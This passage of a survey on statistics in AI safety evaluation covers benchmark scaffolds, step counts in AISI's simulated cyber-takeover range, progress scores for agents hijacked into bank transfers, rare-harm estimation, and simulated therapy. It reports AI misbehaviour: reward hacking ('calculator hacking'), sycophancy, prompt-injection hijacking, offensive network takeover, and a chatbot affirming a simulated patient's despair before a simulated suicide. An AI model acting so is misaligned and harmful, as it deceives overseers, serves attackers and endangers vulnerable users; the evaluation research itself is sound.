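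| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The five models together lost 173 safe answers under map-reduce, and restoring the options recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The share for any one model is uncertain. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from 4% to 67%.

Another part of the drop came from a scoring rule. Gringras counted an answer as unsafe if his program could not extract a choice from it. Under map-reduce, this happened to 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers. Excluding those answers would reduce its loss on the multiple-choice benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7.

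Gringras calls the 7.3-point drop operationally real, since anyone running these benchmarks through this scaffold would see it. It is much weaker evidence that deploying a model with map-reduce makes it less safe, because customers seldom ask multiple-choice questions, so there would usually be no answer options to lose. But a scaffold that loses answer options could also lose a warning or an important detail from a customer's message, and this may explain some of the drop that remained after Gringras restored the options. He says his comparisons can't show how much of the drop is due to format and how much to reasoning, because the prompts that restored the options also told the workers to consider them.

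He did rule out one alternative explanation, that long reasoning by itself makes answers worse. Asking five models to reason at length without splitting the question changed their accuracy by −0.4 to +5.5 points. On the same 200 items, map-reduce lowered their accuracy by 5.5 to 30 points.

### The same questions in two formats

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. He decided to run it after seeing the map-reduce results, but fixed its design before collecting the data. For the two knowledge tests at the bottom of the table, the percentages are for correct answers rather than safe ones.

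| Questions about | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Social bias | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
| General knowledge | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Changing the format moved the scores by about 5 to 20 points, except on the questions about AI, where the sample was only ten items. A developer who switched from multiple-choice to open-ended questions between two releases could therefore report a large fall in sycophancy without changing the model. The format also affected the ranking. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model on the multiple-choice questions, scoring 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus, but Opus scored higher than GPT-5.2 on the open-ended ones, at 75.0% against 60.0%.

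The bias questions had a ceiling effect in open-ended form. Every model scored at least 97.5%, so the test could hardly distinguish between them. In multiple-choice form, scores ranged from 90.0% to 96.7%.

A program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so these gaps may reflect differences between the scorers as well as changes in behaviour. They therefore do not show that models behave more safely when they answer in their own words. A lenient judge could have raised the open-ended scores. Leniency alone would not explain why scores fell on general knowledge, but the judge had different instructions for each benchmark and may have been lenient on some and strict on others. Gringras suggests having people rescore the open-ended answers without knowing which model wrote them.

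The experiment also included a scaffold, which made almost no difference within each format. Of 1,100 multiple-choice answers, 772 were safe or correct both with and without it. The open-ended totals were 837 with the scaffold and 843 without. But this scaffold gave every worker the full question, so these results don't show whether splitting questions causes harm. Format therefore may not explain the whole map-reduce effect.

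### Averages that cancel out

On the sycophancy benchmark, map-reduce raised the average share of non-sycophantic answers by a statistically insignificant 0.4 points. That average combined large changes in opposite directions, so a company deploying either model would learn almost nothing useful from it. Opus's score fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. Llama 4 had little room to get worse because it started so close to the bottom of the scale.

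The critic scaffold looked harmless overall, but it lowered accuracy on one kind of bias question. Some of the bias questions come with a passage that contains the answer, and others with a passage that leaves it open, so that "unknown" is correct. With the critic, accuracy on the first kind fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while accuracy on the second kind rose slightly. In a related experiment, Gringras found that instructions to check aggressively for bias made models answer "unknown" more often when the passage contained the answer.

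Gringras also discovered that the sycophancy questions in his original pre-registration tested factual knowledge, such as whether a model uses a particular mechanism, rather than sycophancy. He added proper sycophancy questions in an addendum and kept the factual ones as a control. No scaffold significantly reduced accuracy on the factual questions, so without the correction he would have reported that scaffolds do not make models more sycophantic.

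Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and this might have subtly favoured Opus. When Opus is excluded from the results, the map-reduce drop is 5.6 points instead of 7.3. He also used simple versions of the scaffolds and measured relatively mild problems such as bias and sycophancy. Tests for dangerous abilities or deception may be more sensitive to format than these, or less. He calls for independent replication.

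### Steps in a simulated cyberattack

Partial progress is easier to record in software than in a laboratory because a program can log every action. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). It imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it.

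In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish.

| Model | Runs ending in full takeover | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 16 of 32 |

If AISI had recorded only full takeovers, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. Opus 4.6 would have looked no better than a model that could not get past the first machine, and Mythos Preview's three successes would have looked like a sudden jump in ability. The step count shows that Opus 4.6, the next-best model, was already getting halfway.

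The averages also hide that much of the six-step gap between the two models comes from the three runs in which Mythos Preview completed the takeover. Its ten runs averaged 22 steps, or about 220 in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of those, so the other seven averaged about 18. That isn't far above Opus 4.6's average of 16, although the comparison favors Opus 4.6 because it leaves out Mythos Preview's complete runs and keeps all of Opus 4.6's runs. A reader who saw only the averages might think Mythos Preview reliably gets six steps further.

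With only ten runs, the completion rate is imprecise. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's May update, which reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. Given nine successes in twenty runs, two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. The newer version also finished a second range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress than the increase from 3 to 6 on the first range.

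Both measures depend on when the testers stop a run. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and The Decoder reports that performance was still improving at that limit. A run that ended at step 22 may have been stuck or may have needed more tokens. Plotting steps against tokens used, as AISI did, helps distinguish a model that has stopped progressing from one that has run out of tokens.

### A progress score for hijacked agents

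Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, apply the same idea to agent hijacking. For each of the attacker's goals, they write down a reference path, which is the sequence of tool calls that would achieve it. They then check how much of that path the agent followed, in order, starting from the first call. Other calls may come in between. If the path has $K$ calls and the agent made the first $M$ of them, the trajectory progress score is

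$$R = \frac{M}{K}.$$

In one example from a simulated bank, the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The bank limits the size of each transfer, so the path has three calls: look up the scheduled payments, make one transfer and make another. An agent that stops after the first transfer scores 2/3. The same run would count as a failure under the attack success rate because the agent did not meet the whole goal, even though money has left the account.

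The score also helps distinguish agents that resist an attack from those that try to obey it but are too weak to succeed. An agent that ignored the attack would usually score 0, while one that failed halfway through would score higher. The second agent might well become dangerous if an upgrade made it more competent, and the success rate alone would not show this risk.

Zhu and Yang still report the success rate alongside the progress score. They count an agent as successful if it achieved the attacker's goal, even if it didn't follow the path.

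### When steps mislead

An average number of steps gives every step equal weight, but steps rarely take equal work. If nine steps of a ten-step attack take minutes and the tenth takes a specialist two weeks, a model that completes nine has done far less than 90% of the work, and completing the tenth would matter more than completing the first nine. How the work is divided also changes the score, since splitting one easy step into three gives extra credit to every model that can do it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes how AISI groups its 32 steps into nine milestones, the last being full takeover. Counting milestones instead of steps could change the gap between two models without any change in what they did. Weighting each step by the time a skilled person needs for it would improve the measure, although difficulty for people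 and difficulty for models can differ.

A list of steps also assumes the agent will take a particular route. In the bank example, an agent that skipped the lookup and went straight to the transfers would score 0 on progress while achieving the attacker's goal. The score can also be too high if the user's own task requires the first step. An agent might look up scheduled payments for the user and score 1/3 without having obeyed the attacker. Testers can measure how often this happens by running the same tasks without an attack.

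In the biology trial, some people bypassed a supposed intermediate stage. In the group with models, 14 people succeeded at virus production but only 10 reached its milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. After the trial, Hong and colleagues had lowered the threshold for success to a fifth of its original level, because they had supplied too little material for the original to be realistic. They did this before learning who was in which group, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either one. But they left the milestone unchanged, so people could now succeed without reaching it.

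A model that completes more steps is not always a greater threat, even when it follows the expected route. In dgavey's Hacker News thread *Evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, a commenter quotes AISI's paper on the range as saying that a model loses no points for setting off security alerts. A noisy attacker that completes 25 steps might be easier to stop than a quiet one that completes 15.

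The most serious problem with measuring average progress arises when one step does all the damage. To leak a confidential file, an agent might have to find it, open it, prepare a message and send it, but only sending it causes harm. One system could always stop before sending, while another sends the message in three runs out of four and does nothing in the fourth. Both would average 75% progress, but only the second would leak the file. Testers should therefore report how often the agent takes the harmful step, whatever else they count.

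Some attacks do damage long before they are complete. An intruder who has taken over half a company's network may already hold passwords and customer records, so scoring the run as a failure would understate the harm. At the other extreme, a virus can't infect anybody unless it works. Whether partial progress deserves credit depends on what an attacker could do with the unfinished result, and testers can usually decide that before they run the test.

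## How much does a clean result show when harm is rare?

Counting partial steps helps when few runs end in the full harm, but many safety tests have no steps to count. The testers send several hundred prompts and get no harmful replies. How much this clean result shows depends on how many prompts they sent, how rare the harm is and how varied the prompts were.

### The highest rate a clean result leaves open

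Suppose a system causes harm with probability $p$ on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of happening. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A tester needs 299 clean trials to bring the limit below 1%. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when reading reports of zero complications, and recommended it for samples of more than 30.

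Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AI safety tests. If a model gives no harmful reply to the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the upper limit on its rate of harmful replies is 0.57%. At that rate, a product that received a million such requests a day would give about 5,700 harmful replies. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would give no harmful replies to 520 prompts 59% of the time. Bringing the upper limit below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no harmful replies.

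An upper limit is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% limits out of caution can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose system A has no failures in 100 trials, and system B has 200 failures in 10,000. A's upper limit is 3% and B's is about 2.2%, so a buyer who compares limits will choose B, even though B failed in 2% of its trials and A in none. The paper recommends stating what is already known as a probability distribution and updating it with the data. The result depends on the distribution chosen. After 520 clean trials, two standard distributions meant to express ignorance give expected failure rates of 0.19% and 0.10%.

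### What a clean result does to the odds

Developers often want to know which of two descriptions fits a system better. Kaur compares an elevated harm rate, $p_u$, with an acceptable one, $p_s$, using a likelihood ratio: the probability of the result at the elevated rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. For $n$ clean trials, the ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n.$$

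Multiplying the prior odds that the rate is elevated by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the acceptable rate. With 520 prompts, an elevated rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05%, a clean result has a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should still give the elevated rate a 44% chance.

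The table repeats this calculation for other pairs of rates, always starting from 50%, and adds the result of seeing exactly one harm in the 520 trials.

| Elevated and acceptable rates | Chance of the elevated rate after no harms | After one harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 7% | 13% |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 44% | 61% |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 49% | 66% |

Kaur points out that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single observed harm at the higher rates, and weaker evidence at the lower ones. But in the top row, a single harm also favours the acceptable rate, because a system with a 1% rate would produce about five harms in 520 trials, while a system with a 0.5% rate would produce two or three. The clean result is stronger there only in that it moves the odds further in the same direction. A single harm counts against the system only when the elevated rate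 is below about 0.27%.

When the elevated rate of harm is only twice the acceptable rate, observing one harm can at most double the odds that the system has the elevated rate. If the test is meant to show whether the system can produce the harm at all, a single reproducible example is nearly conclusive, while a clean result is very little evidence that it can't.

When harm is ten times rarer, testers need about ten times as many clean trials. To cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of ten, they need 458 clean trials when the elevated rate is 1%, 4,602 when it is 0.1% and 46,049 when it is 0.01%. How far the odds should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the starting odds are even, the odds must fall by a factor of 100, which takes 915 clean trials at 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

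Kaur assumes that 100,000 trials is the most anyone could feasibly run. If so, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the elevated rate is below about 0.0014%. Automated tests can exceed 100,000 trials, but at such low rates the judge's false alarms would far outnumber the real harms.

The paper is a single-author preprint that assumes nearly independent trials. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and easy to check, but the harm rates and the two-to-one gap between them are assumptions. A wider gap makes a clean result more informative, but only up to a point. If the alternative to a 0.1% rate were a system that never failed, 520 clean trials would still give a ratio of 0.59.

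### Counting a more frequent outcome

The harm rate depends on the scoring rule, because the rule defines which events count. Suppose 0.01% of a model's replies contain complete instructions for something dangerous, but 1% contain at least one usable step. If testers count only complete instructions, a clean result on 520 prompts barely changes the odds that the model has the elevated rate. If they count usable steps, the same result can cut those odds by a factor of 14, assuming again that the acceptable rate is half the elevated one.

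Measuring a more frequent outcome helps only if that outcome rises and falls with the serious harm, as any surrogate outcome must. A fix that stopped the system from giving isolated steps but not complete instructions would produce a clean result on the frequent outcome without reducing the serious harm.

A clean result doesn't become more informative when the rule fires more often by mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. The measured rates in the earlier example rise from 0.1% and 0.05% to about 1.1% and 1.05%. The likelihood ratio for 520 clean trials stays at 0.77, because false alarms reduce the probability of a clean result by the same factor under both hypotheses.

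### Attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

A skilled attacker can find harms that a fixed list of prompts would almost never trigger, so a failed attack can be better evidence of safety than thousands of clean prompts. Let $q_1$ be the chance that an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and $q_0$ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. If $n$ independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

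$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n.$$

Kaur compares two hypothetical kinds of campaign. Both succeed against 90% of unsafe systems, but the first succeeds against 10% of safe systems and the second against 85%. A campaign of the first kind is one-ninth as likely to fail against an unsafe system as against a safe one (0.1/0.9), so a single failure lowers the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 10%. It would take about 4,400 clean prompts to have the same effect if unsafe systems caused harm on 0.1% of prompts and safe systems on 0.05%. A campaign of the second kind is two-thirds as likely to fail against an unsafe system (0.1/0.15), so one failure lowers the chance only to 40%. Five failures in a row lower it to 12%, which is still slightly weaker evidence than one failure of the first kind.

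The same is true of successful attacks. A success by the first kind of campaign raises the chance that the system is unsafe from 50% to 90%, while a success by the second raises it only to 51%. A test with a 90% attack success rate can therefore be very informative or almost useless. If an attack succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe systems, its result is no evidence of whether a system is safe.

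If an expert sends 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial because the messages are not independent. Repeating the trial means starting again from the beginning, preferably with a different attacker who knows nothing about the first attempt.

Finding $q_1$ and $q_0$ is difficult. Testers can estimate $q_1$ by attacking a model they know to be unsafe, as a positive control. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their attacks on them succeed. Estimating $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. If testers know only an upper bound on $q_0$, using that bound gives a cautious estimate of the strength of the evidence.

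### Prompts that are variants of one another

These calculations assume that each prompt is an independent trial, but benchmarks often contain variants of the same request. If testers count only the 207 AdvBench prompts that Golchin and Wetter kept after removing near-duplicates, the upper limit on the harm rate after a clean result rises from 0.57% to 1.4%.

Survey statisticians correct for such overlap with the design effect,

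$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each group of variants and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a group. The correlation is 0 if variants behave like unrelated prompts and 1 if they always give the same result. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For 520 prompts in 52 groups of ten, a correlation of just 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 and an effective sample of about 274. The upper limit then roughly doubles, to 1.1%. With a correlation of 1, there are effectively 52 prompts and the limit is 5.6%.

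Kaur cautions that putting an effective sample size into the zero-event formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between groups. For the example with a correlation of 0.1, that model gives a limit of about 0.8%. The approximation overcorrects here, but by either method, 520 related prompts provide weaker evidence than 520 independent ones.

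Asking the same question repeatedly causes a similar problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) therefore treats each distinct prompt as the unit of analysis, even when it has 50 replies. In one of its tests, a model gave no misaligned answers in 400 replies to eight questions. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the rate of misaligned replies, which is reasonable for those eight questions but is weak evidence about others. Even if the eight were a random sample, the model could still give at least one misaligned answer in 50 replies on up to 31% of all questions.

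Reports do not always give enough detail to calculate both the share of prompts that led to a harmful response and the share of all responses that were harmful. The share of responses is closer to what users would experience. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 states that the model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, but Kaur could not work out what share of all the responses were harmful.

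A clean result puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for prompts like those in the test, and varied prompts aren't necessarily representative. Kaur found that the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks.

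### Detecting a difference between two systems

To show that a fix worked, testers have to compare two measured rates, and chance variation affects both. The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that really exists. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of prompts needed for each system is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

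where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true rates before and after the fix. The figure 1.645 sets the chance of a false positive at 5%, and 0.842 sets the power at 80%. If a fix halves the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%, the formula gives 3,679 prompts per system. For a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, it gives about 37,000.

A clean result on all 520 AdvBench prompts is more than enough to put a single system's rate below 1%. But a benchmark of that size can be far too small to compare two systems. In Kaur's simulations, it had a 23% chance of detecting the fall from 1% to 0.5%.

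Testers can also start from the number of prompts they can run and calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would detect with the chosen power. With 2,100 prompts per system (the size of the largest benchmark Kaur examined) and a starting harm rate of 1%, the rate would have to fall to about 0.37% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A fix that halved the rate would probably help users, but this test would miss it about four times in ten. If testers report only that the change was "not significant", readers can't tell whether the fix was useless or the test was too small, as with the biology trial's null result.

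### Showing that two systems are equivalent

Testers sometimes want to show that a change did *no* harm, for example that compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has not weakened its safeguards. Failing to find a difference doesn't show this, since a small enough test will rarely detect one even when one exists. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) recommends an equivalence test, in which testers first declare a margin, the largest difference they would consider too small to matter.

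The usual method for showing equivalence is to run two one-sided tests. One tests whether the change could be as low as the bottom of the margin, and the other tests whether it could be as high as the top. The testers conclude that the systems are equivalent only if they can reject both possibilities. At the 5% level, this means checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin.

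Suppose testers run the same attack prompts on a model before and after compression, with a margin of one percentage point either way. The table shows two versions of this invented test, with the same rates but different numbers of prompts.

| | 500 prompts | 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks before compression | 25 (5.0%) | 100 (5.0%) |
| Successful attacks after compression | 24 (4.8%) | 96 (4.8%) |
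| Prompts that stopped working | 10 | 40 |
| Prompts that started working | 9 | 36 |
| 90% interval for the change, in points | −1.6 to +1.2 | −0.9 to +0.5 |
| Equivalent within one point? | Not shown | Yes |

Because both models received the same prompts, the width of the interval depends on how many prompts produced different results from the two models. Of 2,000 prompts, 76 did, so the standard error is $\sqrt{76}/2000$, or 0.44 points. The estimated change of −0.2 points is 0.8 points above the bottom of the margin (1.8 standard errors) and 1.2 points below the top (2.8 standard errors). Both distances exceed the required 1.645 standard errors, so both tests pass. With 500 prompts, the standard error is twice as large and both tests fail. An ordinary significance test would find no significant difference in either case.

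A margin also has to be small compared with the harm rate. A one-point margin may be sensible when attacks succeed 5% of the time. But if the original rate is 0.1%, the rate could rise fivefold and the increase would still be well within that margin. Gringras's two-point margin in the scaffolding study suited safety scores of around 76%, but it would be meaningless for a rare catastrophe.

Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as the original. None had set a numerical margin in advance for what counted as "about as well", and none had released the answers to individual test items needed to check the claim. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models. In 145 of them, the two models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right. These were ability tests, but the same can happen in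 tests of attacks, where the success rate may stay the same even though some attacks have stopped working and others have started to work.

Equivalence tests can need large samples. In one comparison, two compressed versions of a model disagreed on 17.7% of maths problems, and Singh calculates that showing equivalence within two percentage points with 80% power would take 2,730 problems. That figure is too low because the formula gives each of the two tests an 80% chance of passing when the models are truly equal, which leaves only about a 60% chance that both pass. Correcting the formula by replacing 0.842 with 1.282 raises the requirement to about 3,780.

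*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a well-supported null result. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight language models and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers were no better than guesses, and an equivalence test put any real ability within 0.15 percentage points of chance on the scale used. As a positive control, Ferrara ran the same procedure on a model trained to notice such changes, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. This shows that the test can detect a strong ability, but not that it would detect a weak one.

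The conclusion also applies only to the outcome Ferrara tested. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer every time but was noticeably less confident when its computations had been altered, which a test that recorded only the answer would have missed.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

When testers can't practically run enough trials to observe a rare harm, they can try to estimate how often it occurs. One approach is to make the harm more common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create an unsafe version of a model by altering its internal activity, sample replies from that version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the unsafe version. Suppose the original gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version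 once in 10. Five hundred samples from the original would probably contain no harmful replies, while 500 from the unsafe version would contain about 50. In a simplified case where each of those 50 has a weight of 1/1,000, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000.

The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method needs access to the model's internals, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on small open models. They also found that rewording a request could change the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply to one question about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but 19% for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. Even a precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be far off for other wordings of the same request.

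The researchers also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests, up from 1.6% with a single reply per request. A judge that wrongly flags even one in 10,000 harmless replies could account for much of this rise, because false alarms accumulate over repeated attempts.

Another approach extrapolates from a few attempts per request to many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a beta-binomial model to estimate how the chance of success varies between requests. In one of the paper's simulation settings, the average chance is about 9% per attempt. If every request had that chance, almost all would succeed within 100 attempts, but with the variation in the fitted model, only about 74% would. According to the paper, the forecast may change if the mix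 of requests does.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small set of queries to a much larger one. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test query produces the harmful output, convert it to a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores:

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of queries that score above $\psi$. Extending the line gives the score that one query in 100,000 should exceed, for instance. Under this model, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies $-\ln p$ for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harm, and the worst in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Two more steps of the same size bring it to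 4.1, so the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 is a 1.7% chance of harm.

Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. Their forecasts for chemical and biological misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any harmful answer. They also drew the small and large sets from the same source, whereas real users and attackers may change what they ask.

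The method did worse in a later test on real prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, a forecast extrapolated from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

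Schwarzer and Niekum identify two causes of such underestimates. The highest scores may rise faster than a straight line predicts, or the larger set may contain a rare kind of prompt that the smaller one lacks. Curve fitting cannot solve the second problem if the common prompts carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their worst failures become easier to forecast, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes checks that testers should set in advance, including whether the curve fits the data and whether the estimate stays stable when the cut-off for "extreme" scores moves.

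*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the rates from real use, and also analysed earlier releases. Among 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, were right in 7.

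The forecasts of the rates themselves were less impressive. On the pre-registered comparison for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model, partly because many rates barely changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in use was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, which better engineering might fix.

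They also predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 0.003%. By the rule of three, ruling out a higher rate takes about 100,000 clean replies and a judge that catches every case. They used the same model-based graders before and after release, so the forecast and the outcome could agree closely even if the graders missed a kind of harm both times.

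## What do outcome measures miss in simulated settings?

Williams and colleagues started their simulation from real users' conversations, but in many tests a language model simulates the user and may also generate what happens to that person afterwards. Testers can then study weeks of contact and consequences as serious as suicide without putting real people at risk. However, the results also depend on the simulated person, not only on the system under test.

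### Therapy with simulated patients

*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues, 2026) simulated treatment for alcohol use disorder. Gemini 2.5 Pro played 15 patients who differed in severity, other illnesses and readiness to change. Each patient had ten scores from 1 to 5 for states such as hopelessness and craving. After every message from the therapist, Gemini updated these scores and then wrote the patient's reply.

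The researchers tested four AI therapists: ChatGPT with almost no instructions, ChatGPT and Gemini each with detailed instructions for motivational interviewing, and the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI. Motivational interviewing is a style of counselling that draws out the patient's own reasons to change. For comparison, some patients read instalments of a government booklet about drinking, and others met a harmful agent told to shame and insult them. Each of the six conditions had 30 courses of treatment with four weekly sessions each, and the more common types of patient appeared more than once.

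After each session, a language model read the transcript and wrote an account of the patient's week. It chose any plausible adverse outcomes from a list of ten, including relapse, dropping out of treatment and suicide.

Long conversations can reveal harm that builds up gradually. In one set of Character.AI transcripts, a simulated patient compared depression to a flooded mine, and the agent debated how to feel along the walls. The agent later agreed that the patient's mind was a "torture machine", and eventually that the patient was broken. The patient then died by suicide. Few of the early messages would alarm a judge who read them one at a time.

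The agent's messages are direct evidence of how the product behaves, but the simulated death is only another model's prediction of what a person might do. Steenstra and colleagues argue that replies like these are reason enough to keep a product off the market, however realistic the patient was. That is partly persuasive, but an unrealistic patient could lead an agent into conversations that real patients would never start. Nine clinicians and graduate students rated the simulated patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5 on average. One of them complained of a "metaphor argument" between two AIs stuck in a loop, which sounds a lot like the flooded mine. The transcripts therefore show that the agent can fail in this way, but not how often it would with people.

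### When patients leave early

Only 369 of the 720 planned sessions took place, because patients dropped out or died in the weeks between sessions. The harmful agent lost all 30 of its patients after the first session, so Steenstra and colleagues used only that session to compare it with the other agents.

Surprisingly, the harmful agent's patients had fewer self-harm crises (messages that expressed clear suicidal intent or severe self-injury) than patients in the other groups. The published regression coefficients and p-values imply one such crisis with the harmful agent and between 12 and 23 in each of the other groups. Steenstra and colleagues suggest that the harmful agent's patients dropped out before they could express that much distress.

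Dropout cannot explain the pattern, because the comparison covers only the first session and patients dropped out in the week after it. But patients could also end a session early, and walking out on an abusive therapist would leave less time for a crisis to appear. A full session allowed 48 patient messages. If the other groups used all 48 and a crisis was equally likely at every message, the harmful agent's sessions would have had to average about four patient messages to reduce 12 expected crises to one. Chance could account for part of the gap, so the sessions need not have been that short. Comparing only the opening messages of every session would test whether early endings explain the pattern.

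Patients may also have confided less in an agent that insulted them. The booklet group had about 16 self-harm crises, even though a booklet cannot bully readers or encourage them to confide. (The simulated readers produced private thoughts instead of messages, so they had nobody to hide their distress from.) Many of the crises therefore probably reflected distress the patients already had. If so, the count partly measures how much patients disclosed, and a therapist who got them to talk about suicide would look worse than one who silenced them.

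Early departures also affect the totals for the whole course. The dropout figures below are calculated from the regression coefficients, given that all 30 of the harmful agent's patients left.

| Condition | Dropouts after the first session, out of 30 | Adverse outcomes over the whole course |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal instructions | 17 | 217 |
| Gemini, counselling instructions | 12 | 262 |
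| Character.AI | 13 | 268 |
| ChatGPT, counselling instructions | 8 | 362 |
| Booklet | 2 | 489 |

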